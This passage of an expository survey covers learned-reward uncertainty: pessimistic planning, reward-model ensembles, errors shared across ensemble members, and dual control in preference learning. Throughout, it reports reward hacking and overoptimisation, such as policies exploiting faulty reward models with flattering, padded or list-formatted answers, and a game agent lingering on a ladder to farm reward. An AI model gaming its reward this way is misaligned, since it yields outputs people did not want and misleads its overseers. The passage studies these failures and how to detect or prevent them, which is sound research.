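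A deployed robot would need people to rank the pairs, and this worked less well. When the person who had labelled the training data also supplied the 100 rankings, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. Both had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the remaining pairs were easier, so agreement on them looked too good. After a correction for the ties, the robot also succeeded in all 10 runs with the first person's rankings. But this kind of correction cannot detect a mistake that the learned reward shares with the person checking it.

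The most effective remedy was better coverage. When Bakshi and Bose took 250 of the 500 drawer comparisons from the planner's own attempts, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. The tasks were small and simulated, with two human judges and mostly 10 runs per setting, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other robots. The theorem also covers only the choice among plans at each step, not harm that appears beyond the planning horizon.

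### Learning to compare instead of to score

The failure with close pairs suggests that a system might do better by learning which of two candidates is better, without estimating how good either is. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies this for responses that are either good or bad. The system draws several candidates from the reference policy and has to pick a good one.

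In one of their examples, a cutoff separates good responses from bad ones. Suppose each prompt describes a shelf and asks for a load it can safely carry. The possible answers run from 1 to 101 kg, and every answer up to the shelf's limit is good. Each shelf's limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, with no pattern across shelves to learn. The reference policy answers with the limit half the time and with 1 kg above it the other half.

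A learned reward that labels each answer good or bad can't determine a new shelf's limit. When the candidates include both answers, a system that picks one labelled good, breaking ties at random, succeeds at most 50.5% of the time, however many shelves are in the training data. The lower of two loads is always at least as safe, so a system that compares the candidates and chooses the lower load is right every time. If this rule is built in, the system needs no training data.

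Pessimism also solves the shelf problem, because as long as at least one candidate is good, the lightest is the only one that every remaining reward function rates as good. Hanneke and colleagues therefore give another example, in which pessimism fails. Each prompt has two possible responses. On every prompt but one, the first response is good and the second may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, which is unknown, the second is good and the first may be good or bad. For any new prompt, some plausible reward function rates the first response as bad and another rates the second as bad, so the pessimistic method gives both the lowest score and has no basis for choosing. A comparator that always ranks the first response higher is wrong on at most one prompt.

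Their general method trains a comparator on pairs in which exactly one response is good. At test time, the system runs the comparator on every pair of candidates in a tournament and returns the candidate with the most wins. Suppose 3 of 10 candidates are good and the comparator is right on every pair with one good and one bad response. Each good candidate then has at least 7 wins, because it beats all 7 bad ones. A bad candidate can beat only the other 6 bad ones, so the winner must be good.

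The system also has to draw enough candidates. If the reference policy gives a good response 20% of the time, 27 candidates are enough to keep the chance that none is good to at most 0.5%. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the tournament works, given enough data, whenever any method can. The condition is a limit on how many pairs of responses can each be ranked either way, regardless of how the others are ranked. Without this limit, past comparisons may give no information about new ones.

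These results don't rule out learning a reward and then optimising it. The learned rewards in the shelf example can take only two values, and a score that fell as the load got heavier would solve it. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued rewards are enough in general. They also assume that the labels are error-free and that the true reward is among the candidates. A comparator is a point estimate too, so the tournament succeeds by estimating something easier, without planning over uncertainty.

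### The price of pessimism

Pessimistic planning gives up some average reward to protect against bad cases. Suppose a familiar option is worth exactly 1, and a new one has a normal posterior with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A planner that scores each option at two standard deviations below its mean gives the new option 0.5 and stays with the familiar one. It gives up 0.5 on average, although the new option has an 84% chance of being better. If the posterior is accurate and only average reward matters, choosing the familiar option is a mistake.

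Pessimistic planning often gives up little reward compared with the danger it avoids. In the example with the unreliable source, the pessimistic method picks the plain answer until it has about 1,600 comparisons to confirm that a summary helps. Until then it loses 0.1, but it avoids a 27% chance of losing 1 or more. If the best policy uses responses that the data hardly cover, though, a pessimistic method may never find it. It is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the policies that the data cover.

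In Bakshi and Bose's results, caution helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On HalfCheetah, the calibrated rule scored 357, below the starting policy's 412 and far below the 521 of a bolder rule that set its temperature automatically. The calibrated rule also missed some of the available gain on the window task. But it did much better than the bolder rule on the drawer and plate tasks, where the bolder rule kept only 72% and 60% of the starting policy's return.

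The right amount of pessimism depends on how large the errors are where the system will search, and designers can't tell this from the learned reward alone. Huang, Block and colleagues chose β by checking answers against known solutions, and Bakshi and Bose needed 100 new rankings. If designers underestimate the errors, the system can still exploit them, and if they overestimate them, it gives up improvements that the data would support.

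## Measuring a reward model's uncertainty and acting on it

Pessimistic planning requires an estimate of how wrong the learned reward might be, but an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score with no margin of error. Researchers estimate that margin in several ways.

### Estimating the uncertainty

The most common method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement about a response as a measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five copies of one pretrained model on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

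Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it compares the responses, so two models can agree on which responses are better and still score the same response 5 points apart. The lowest score in an ensemble may then reflect only this arbitrary constant. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

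Running several large models takes a lot of memory and compute, so many ensembles share most of their parameters. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring layers share one language model, so the ensemble takes about 9 gigabytes of storage instead of 90. The layers had identical training but gave different scores to the same responses.

Another approach keeps a single reward model and estimates the uncertainty in its last layer. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the embedding e as reliable and only the weights as uncertain. Their formula is

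uncertainty = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where the matrix M summarises the embeddings in the training data and b sets the level of confidence. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the data contain 99 responses at (1, 0) and three at (0, 1). M starts with 1 in each diagonal position, so the data bring these entries to 100 and 4. With b = 1, the uncertainty is √(1/100) = 0.1 for a new response at (1, 0), 0.5 for one at (0, 1) and 1.5 for one at (0, 3). The formula works only as well as the embedding does. If the network gives a strange response the same embedding as a familiar one, both get the same uncertainty.

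*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian version of the last layer, and finds that none is consistently best. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that train only the final layers did much better when they started from a model already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The comparison didn't include optimising a policy, so it doesn't show which uncertainty estimates would stay reliable under strong optimisation.

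### Why an average isn't cautious

Coste and colleagues compare three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies them to three invented responses. One of the five models overrates the flattering response, and all five overrate the padded one.

| Response | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
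|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| Padded | −1.0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks the flattering response above the plain one, while the two cautious rules rank the plain one higher. As Coste and colleagues point out, a policy can raise the mean by exploiting a single faulty model. With five models, raising one model's score by 20 raises the mean by 4. Averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between models, so the mean is usually a better estimate than one model's score. But it is still a point estimate, and a planner that maximises it is risk-neutral. None of the rules helps with the padded response.

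Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards, at a price of β per unit of KL divergence from the original distribution. The resulting reward is

−β × log(average of exp(−reward/β)).

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the distribution is normal with variance σ², the formula becomes the mean minus σ²/(2β), so β = 1 gives the half-variance penalty in the table. The flattering response's scores are far from normal, and the exact formula gives 0.72 while the variance penalty gives −0.82, which is lower than any of the five scores. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical relative error of 71% according to Hahami and colleagues.

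They also derive a formula with the opposite signs, in which uncertainty raises the reward, by treating exp(reward/β) as a probability and averaging it over the possible rewards. But a planner that maximises average reward needs only the posterior mean, even with a KL penalty, so penalising uncertainty is a decision about risk or about how far to trust the posterior.

### What ensembles achieved

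Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In one version they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. Most of the learned reward models had 44 million parameters.

With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model when labels were clean, and by 70 to 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold reward rose and then fell under the mean but didn't fall under the two cautious rules. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which considerably lowered final performance.

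Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models, differing only in random seed, at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

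Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, a separate evaluator preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model. The ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores, which usually matched or nearly matched the best of the other rules. Taking the lowest score was generally worse. The contrast with Coste and colleagues may be partly because Eisenstein and colleagues used a weaker search, best-of-64 at most.

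Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that all the models shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in a list format, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is harder to fault. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

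Some recent results from simpler settings are more encouraging. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among human annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simulated control and decision tasks.

### A written reward as evidence

An ensemble's spread comes from accidents of training. A posterior instead starts from an explicit assumption about how the evidence arose. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers have a particular training environment in mind and tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

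P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour there, and the written reward doesn't include one. Suppose the plausible weights are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Their mean is zero, so a planner that uses the mean will cross lava whenever that is shorter. The researchers' robot goes round the lava because their planner draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them.

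The same method also worked when two sensors disagreed. Both had always identified the terrain correctly in training, but in the test one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. The robot therefore went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

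The robot avoided lava reliably when it could observe terrain types directly. In a harder version, lava appeared only as unusual sensor readings. The method still worked when the designer had defined the reward on the raw readings, but it worked less well when the reward used a classifier that could identify only dirt, grass and targets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold.

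The planner can look for the worst reward function once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one function values two squares at 2 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 2. A path through both squares earns 2 whichever function is right. Taking the worst value at each step scores that path at 0, so the planner would prefer a path that earns only 1 and would gain no protection by doing so. The stepwise version was still more robust in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because a small sample of reward functions probably contains a low value for each type of terrain, but may not contain one function that is low for all of them.

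Zhang, Ton and colleagues train a language model against a worst-case reward model. Of the plausible sets of values for the reward model's last-layer weights, they use the one that gives the language model's responses as a whole the lowest reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response for its own uncertainty.

### Crossing an unknown square

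*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces QVIRL, a method that infers a posterior over rewards from an expert's demonstrations. In a small example, a robot knows the reward of every square in a grid except one. Its prior for that square has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and it has watched one demonstration, which fits either route to the goal.

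From the corner, the robot can cross the unknown square or go round it. Under the posterior mean reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going round 5.2, so the robot crosses. If the planner instead subtracts two standard deviations from each mean reward, crossing is worth 2.7 and the robot goes round. Each standard deviation lowers the value of crossing by about 2.65, so the decision changes at a penalty of just over one standard deviation.

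Bajgar and colleagues also ran experiments on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the true posterior, and with AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation. One planner maximised the average return over the posterior, and a cautious one maximised the average return in the worst tenth of cases. The returns below are under the true reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 100.

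| Method | 90% intervals that contained the true reward | Return, average-case planner | Return, cautious planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Caution made little difference or slightly lowered the return with the two well-calibrated posteriors, but it helped a great deal with AVRIL's overconfident one, though the result was still far below the others. This fits the theory that caution helps more when the posterior is wrong. But AVRIL's posterior left some uncertainty for the cautious planner to act on, and there may be no such uncertainty when all the candidates share an error.

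### Errors that every model shares

Suppose every model in an ensemble scores long answers 2 points too high. The scores and the disagreement between models would be the same if people really did value long answers that much, so no calculation from the scores alone can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for any error that all the models share. Averaging more models doesn't remove a shared error either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

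Partly shared errors also limit what an ensemble can do. If the errors of J equally accurate models have an average correlation of ρ, averaging the models reduces the variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the average score can overstate the quality of the best-looking of K responses. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and K is 1,000, the bound is 3.7 for one model, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for a hundred. With a hundred independent models it would be 0.4.

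A shared error can come from how developers interpret human choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when people prefer something because of what it leads to, but the reward model scores it as good in itself. In their three-state example, the system moves from an ordinary waiting state to an unpleasant but necessary intermediate state, then to the goal, and then back to waiting. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

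Suppose the true reward is −1 for the step and 20 for the goal, and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in 15. Repeating the whole cycle earns 1.12 per turn on average. Staying on the step earns −1, the worst possible result.

People who compare short clips will prefer one that ends on the step to one that ends in the ordinary state, because they know the goal comes right after the step. The usual fitting method assumes people judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves, the fitted reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant.

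| State | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Step | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Under the fitted reward, staying on the step earns 16.8 per turn and repeating the cycle earns 2.1, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Even a partial confusion of means and ends can cause this. With these numbers, a reward that is 87% true reward and 13% long-run value makes staying on the step look best. The share of long-run value needed can be even smaller when the goal is more valuable and harder to revisit.

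Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. Finishing would have ended the game, so the agent stayed on the top rung, where it could collect learned reward indefinitely.

With more data of this kind, the members of an ensemble would all converge on the same wrong reward, so taking their lowest score or penalising their variance would change nothing.

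### Finding a shared error

One response is to make the models more varied. Using different pretraining seeds helped Eisenstein and colleagues, but all their reward models for a task learned from the same human labels. In the example of the step and the goal, the models need to differ in what they assume about people. A model that allowed for people's expectations could recover the true reward of −1 for the step, while a standard one would give it 16.8. A pessimistic planner would use the lower of the two rewards, under which staying on the step earns −1 per turn and repeating the cycle earns 1.12, so it would choose the cycle. This works only if somebody has thought of the alternative assumption. Marklund and colleagues doubt that developers can ever separate means from ends perfectly.

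Developers can also check the uncertainty estimates on the responses the optimiser produces. Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models grew during reinforcement learning, so a spread measured beforehand would have been too small. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval by checking how often it contains the right answer on held-out data, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. The standard guarantee for conformal prediction covers only new cases that resemble the held-out ones, and optimisation produces cases that don't. Similarly, Afrin and Shihab's bound extends to a search that learns from earlier scores only if the limit on errors still holds given everything the search has found so far. Bakshi and Bose's calibrated planner came closer to meeting these conditions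 because people ranked the planner's own proposals.

Fresh labels like these can reveal a shared error because they come from outside the ensemble, but the labels have errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if only one judge provides the labels, the judge's random mistakes look exactly like an error that all the models share. If two judges make independent mistakes, developers can solve this problem by measuring each model's errors against both judges and keeping only the variation that appears in both sets of measurements. Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work in different ways, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this, because their main evaluator, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, detected less reward hacking than a language model that hadn't seen those data.

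The kind of label also matters. Collecting new comparisons of short clips, even from many more people, would repeat the confusion between the step and the goal, because the judges would still be anticipating what comes next. Comparing complete runs would avoid this because the judges would see everything that happened.

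## When actions also determine what is learned

When a system gathers new evidence as it works, its actions partly determine which of its mistakes can be discovered. A robot that never opens a door never learns what is behind it, and a language model gets no judgments on answers it never gives. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in papers from 1960 and 1961, because each action both steers the system and produces evidence for later decisions. Certainty equivalence accounts for how actions steer the system but ignores the evidence they produce.

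### A weed and a bush

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating earns a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10% chance that eating at a nearby bush earns 150 per step, and otherwise it earns nothing. The caterpillar can find out which is true only by eating there. Moving between the plants takes one step and gives a reward of −5. The discount factor is 0.95 per step.

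Eating at the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. The bush earns 15 per step on average, so moving there forever is worth −5 + 0.95 × 15/0.05 = 280. A certainty-equivalent agent compares fixed plans like these and chooses the weed. Eating there reveals nothing about the bush, so the agent never has a reason to reconsider.

A better plan is to try the bush once and return if it is barren. If the bush is rich, the caterpillar stays and earns 150/0.05 = 3,000, counted from its first bite. If the bush is barren, the bite earns nothing, the return trip costs 5 one step later, and the caterpillar then eats at the weed. That is worth −0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374. On arrival, the plan is therefore worth

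0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 ≈ 637,

and at the weed it is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600.

The trip has a 90% chance of leaving the caterpillar 69 worse off than if it had stayed, and a 10% chance of leaving it 2,425 better off. Trying the bush is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is rich exceeds about 2.8%, but a certainty-equivalent agent moves only if that probability exceeds 14.9%. Between those two probabilities, the agent wrongly stays and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

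Even if the certainty-equivalent agent landed on the bush by accident, it would leave without tasting anything, because it values a bite followed by a return to the weed at 389 and an immediate return at 394. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369 instead of 389, but their formula gives 389.) The bite is actually worth 637, because the agent would change its plan if the bush turned out to be rich.

### Planning over beliefs

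A planner can find the better plan by treating its own belief as part of the situation it is in. Let s be the physical state, b the belief and γ the discount factor. The best achievable value then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

V(s, b) = max over actions of [average reward under b + γ × average of V(s′, b′)].

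Here s′ is the next state and b′ is the posterior after the agent sees the result of its action. In the example, one bite changes the probability that the bush is rich from 10% to either 100% or 0%, and the equation accounts for what the caterpillar would do in each case. Certainty equivalence replaces b′ with b, as if the agent would never learn anything more.

The equation can rarely be solved. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) explains that the belief may need infinitely many numbers to describe it, that V usually has no formula, and that a table of the best action for every belief would be far too large to store. Suppose a planner has made 100 trials in total, each of which succeeded or failed. With two options to try, it could have any of 176,851 records of how often each option succeeded and failed. With ten options, there are about 5 × 10²¹. The statistician John Gittins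 found a shortcut for independent options like these, but most problems have none.

The best-known exception is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, whose solution is the certainty-equivalent rule. Elsewhere, engineers have to approximate. Tse distinguishes "feedback" controllers, which use all the measurements so far but don't anticipate later ones, from "closed-loop" controllers, which also plan for what they will learn. Certainty-equivalent controllers are feedback controllers, and so are many controllers that account for uncertainty.

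### Caution, probing and turning off

The exact solution can depart from certainty equivalence in two ways. The controller may be cautious and, like Brainard's policymaker, act less strongly when it is unsure what its action will do. It may also probe, which means acting differently, and often more strongly, to learn. Caution and probing can change the action in opposite directions.

Suppose a cart is 1 unit from its target, and a push of size u changes the distance from x to

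x − b × u + disturbance,

where the disturbance has variance 1. The controller's belief about the effect b has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 2, so it hardly knows which way a push will move the cart. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, gives formulas for this kind of system, from which the following figures come.

| Push | Expected squared distance afterwards | Variance of the belief about b afterwards |
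|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (best for one step) | 1.99 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 5.64 | 0.80 |
| 5 (certainty equivalence) | 101 | 0.04 |

A controller that looks one step ahead and allows for its uncertainty barely pushes. The variance of its belief therefore falls only from 4 to 3.96, so it is just as cautious at the next step. Control engineers call this "turn-off". Certainty equivalence pushes hard and learns a great deal by accident, but it makes the expected squared distance extremely large. A push of 1 removes four-fifths of the variance, though it gives an expected squared distance 3.65 higher than the cautious push does. This is worthwhile if the task lasts more than a few steps, because a controller that knew b could hold the expected squared distance at 1, whereas without any pushes it would rise by 1 every step.

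Turn-off is temporary in this system. The cautious push is proportional to the cart's distance from its target, so once disturbances have carried the cart far enough away, even a cautious controller pushes hard enough to learn. By then, the delay has already led to larger errors.

Bar-Shalom splits the expected cost of an action into three parts: the cost if every unknown equalled its best estimate, the cost of uncertainty that the controller can't reduce, and the cost of uncertainty that it could reduce by probing. The split approximates later costs with a second-order expansion, but it gives a rough test of whether certainty equivalence is adequate. In a simulated interception with six unknown parameters, the probing part made up about 80% of the cost. Over only 20 runs of that simulation, a controller that planned for its own learning did about 85% better than certainty equivalence.

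Two models of the US economy, fitted to the same data under different assumptions, gave different results. In the first, which had five unknown parameters, the irreducible part dominated, so a planner needed to be cautious but had little to gain from experiments. In the second, which had three unknown parameters, the best-estimate part dominated, and the certainty-equivalent action was close to the best one. All three problems had uncertain parameters, but probing mattered in only one.

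### Cheaper ways to plan for learning

Tse's method summarises the belief by its mean and covariance. For each candidate action, it predicts how uncertain the controller will be afterwards and estimates the later cost near a plan that assumes no noise. It applies the best action found, takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation.

Other methods add exploration to a simple rule. Dearden and colleagues raise each action's estimated value by the average gain from learning its value exactly. This bonus disappears when no plausible value would change the agent's choice. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. It still optimises a point estimate, but the estimate can change with each draw. A caterpillar that made a fresh draw at every step on the weed would have a 10% chance of setting out for the bush each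 time. If it kept the draw that sent it there until it had tasted the bush, its expected total would be 544, compared with 600 for the best plan and 420 for certainty equivalence.

Many reinforcement learning systems instead give the agent a bonus for surprise, which can lead it to neglect the real reward. Lidayan and colleagues simulated a row of eight states with the only real reward at the far end. Near the start was a "noisy TV", an action with random results that the agent could never learn to predict. With a large enough bonus for prediction errors, the agent learned to watch the TV and collected almost no real reward. Watching the TV always produced new data, but none that could improve the agent's choices.

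Their remedy is to give the agent a bonus for increases in a running measure of what it has learned, which has an upper limit and never falls. Once the agent stops learning, it gets no further bonus by staying where it is. They prove that bonuses of this form leave the best final policy unchanged. In the simulation, the repaired bonus helped the agent find the real reward sooner than with no bonus.

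### Stuck at a wrong answer

The caterpillar never gathers any evidence about the bush. Less obviously, a certainty-equivalent system can update its estimate after every action and still settle on a wrong one.

A decision-maker who repeatedly fits a straight line to past results, and then acts as if the line were exact, can settle on the wrong action. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved this for a decision-maker who tries to bring an outcome to a target and must keep the action within fixed limits. For some true parameters, there is a positive probability that the actions converge to one of the limits, although the best action lies elsewhere. A few misleading early results can send the action to the limit, and results from a single action provide little evidence about how the outcome would change under another. This had looked unlikely in the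 1970s, when Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated the rule and found that it converged to the correct one.

den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extend the proof to a shop that sets prices. If expected sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and the noise is normal, then with positive probability a certainty-equivalent seller charges the highest permitted price from the third period onwards. As they point out, a manager who saw this happen would simply raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle at a wrong value well inside the range, which is harder to notice.

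Suppose true expected sales are 100 − 10p at price p. The best price is 5, which brings in 250 per period on average. A seller who believes that expected sales are 60 − 4.29p will charge 7 and expect to sell about 30. True average sales at that price are also 30, so the results keep confirming the estimate, and the seller earns 40 less per period than at the best price while this continues. There are infinitely many such self-confirming estimates.

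If the aim is to hit a fixed target, and the model correctly predicts that the chosen action will hit it, the model's errors about other actions do no harm. This is why Lai and Robbins could design a modified rule for the target problem whose total regret over T periods grows only like log T. In several pricing problems, other researchers have proved that the best possible rate is √T.

*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) shows that the failure can occur without limits on the actions. In its main example, the outcome is θ × x plus noise with standard deviation 3, where x is the action and the unknown θ is 2.5. The rule subtracts 1 from the current estimate of θ and uses the result as x. If the estimate reaches 1, the action is zero, the outcome is pure noise and the estimate never changes again. When the estimate is near 1, the actions are small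 and each outcome gives little information about θ, so the estimate stays near 1.

In 2,000 simulated runs, about 20% converged to the wrong value of 1, and those runs were still stuck there after 30,000 periods. Keskin and Zeevi prove that only two outcomes are possible. The estimate converges to the truth if the sum of the squared actions grows without limit, and to 1 if the sum stays finite. The second outcome always has a positive probability.

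Planning for learning doesn't always prevent this, because the evidence is sometimes worth less than the reward the agent would give up to get it. With a discount factor below about 0.82, the best plan for the caterpillar is to stay at the weed and never find out. McLennan and a co-author prove more generally that if a short-sighted agent can fall into a "learning trap", so can an agent that values experiments, provided it discounts the future heavily enough.

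### What restores learning

Keskin and Zeevi prove that, in their model, plain certainty equivalence always learns the true value if the permitted estimates exclude the one that leads to an action of zero. Every action is then informative, so no deliberate exploration is needed. This case is the easiest to recognise in advance, because it only requires checking that every action the rule might choose would reveal something about the unknown quantity.

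When two or more quantities are unknown, actions also have to vary. *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Lai and Wei, 1982) gives conditions under which estimates converge even though earlier results influence later actions. The seller's estimates converge if the sum of squared deviations of past prices from their average grows faster than the logarithm of the number of periods. This condition is weak, but a price that settles too quickly does not meet it.

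Den Boer and Zwart enforce the variation directly. Their seller charges the certainty-equivalent price unless it lies within a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices, in which case the seller charges the best price outside the interval. Suppose the stuck seller's taboo interval runs from 6.7 to 7.3 and the seller charges 6.7. The wrong model predicts sales of 31.3 at that price, but true average sales are 33, and the difference reveals the model's error after enough periods.

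The interval has to shrink, or the seller could never charge the best price. Den Boer and Zwart prove that if the required variance of past prices falls like t^(α−1), for any α between ½ and 1, total regret grows no faster than about T^α + T^(1−α) log T. The first term is the revenue lost to deliberate variation, and the second is the revenue lost to poor estimates. Setting α just above ½ brings the growth close to √T. The minimum standard deviation of prices after 10,000 periods is then only about a tenth of its initial value.

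Natural randomness can replace deliberate experiments. Suppose the seller's cost per item varies between 0 and 2 for outside reasons. With straight-line demand, the certainty-equivalent price rises by half of any increase in cost, so the stuck seller would sometimes charge 8. Its model predicts 25.7 sales at that price, but the true average is 20. The seller can then learn the slope of demand from its ordinary sales.

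The randomness must affect the actions, though. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true θ rise and fall within a fixed range, 20% of runs still got stuck at 1. When θ wandered without limit, often passing near 1, about 45% got stuck. Over 96% of runs kept track of θ only when it drifted steadily away from 1, which made the results more and more informative.

They also propose a remedy that requires no deliberate experiments, estimating θ only from a window of recent results. If the last ten actions were all 0.1, an estimate from those results alone has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it will almost certainly jump away from 1 and produce a large, informative action. An estimate from the whole history stays where it is because the early results were more informative. Their method adjusts the length of the window as results arrive, so the estimate avoids getting stuck and still converges to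 the truth when θ is constant.

### Learning a reward in rounds

Developers who train a language model on preferences often work in rounds. The current policy produces pairs of responses, people judge them, and the developers refit the reward model and update the policy. The policy therefore influences which of the reward model's errors the judges can correct.

The uninformative action here is to show the judges the same response twice. Suppose there are two possible responses, which the reference policy gives equally often, and early judgments have led the reward model to rate the worse one 1 point higher. Suppose also that both members of each pair shown to the judges come from the policy. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the policy still gives the better response 27% of the time, so the members differ in 39% of pairs and the judgments soon reveal the error. With β = 0.1, the policy gives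 the better response about once in 22,000 times and only about one pair in 11,000 contains both responses, so learning almost stops while the reward model still rates the worse response higher.

Drawing one member of each pair from the reference policy solves this particular problem, because half of all pairs then contain both responses. Wu and colleagues assume this kind of sampling in their guarantee for greedy collection, which adds no deliberate exploration.

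It doesn't help with responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives, but optimism can. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in 10,000 and no judge has seen it. If its highest plausible reward is 5 and that of the familiar responses is 0, an optimistic system with β = 0.5 will give it 69% of the time. The judges will then see it almost at once, and its score will fall if it is bad.

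*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar effect without calculating what is plausible. It applies direct preference optimisation in rounds and adds one term to the training objective, which lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. This shifts probability towards less usual responses unless the comparisons count against them. Xie and colleagues also prove that greedy collection can fail with as few as two possible responses, if one is very rare under the reference policy. The number of rounds greedy collection needs can grow exponentially with 1/β.

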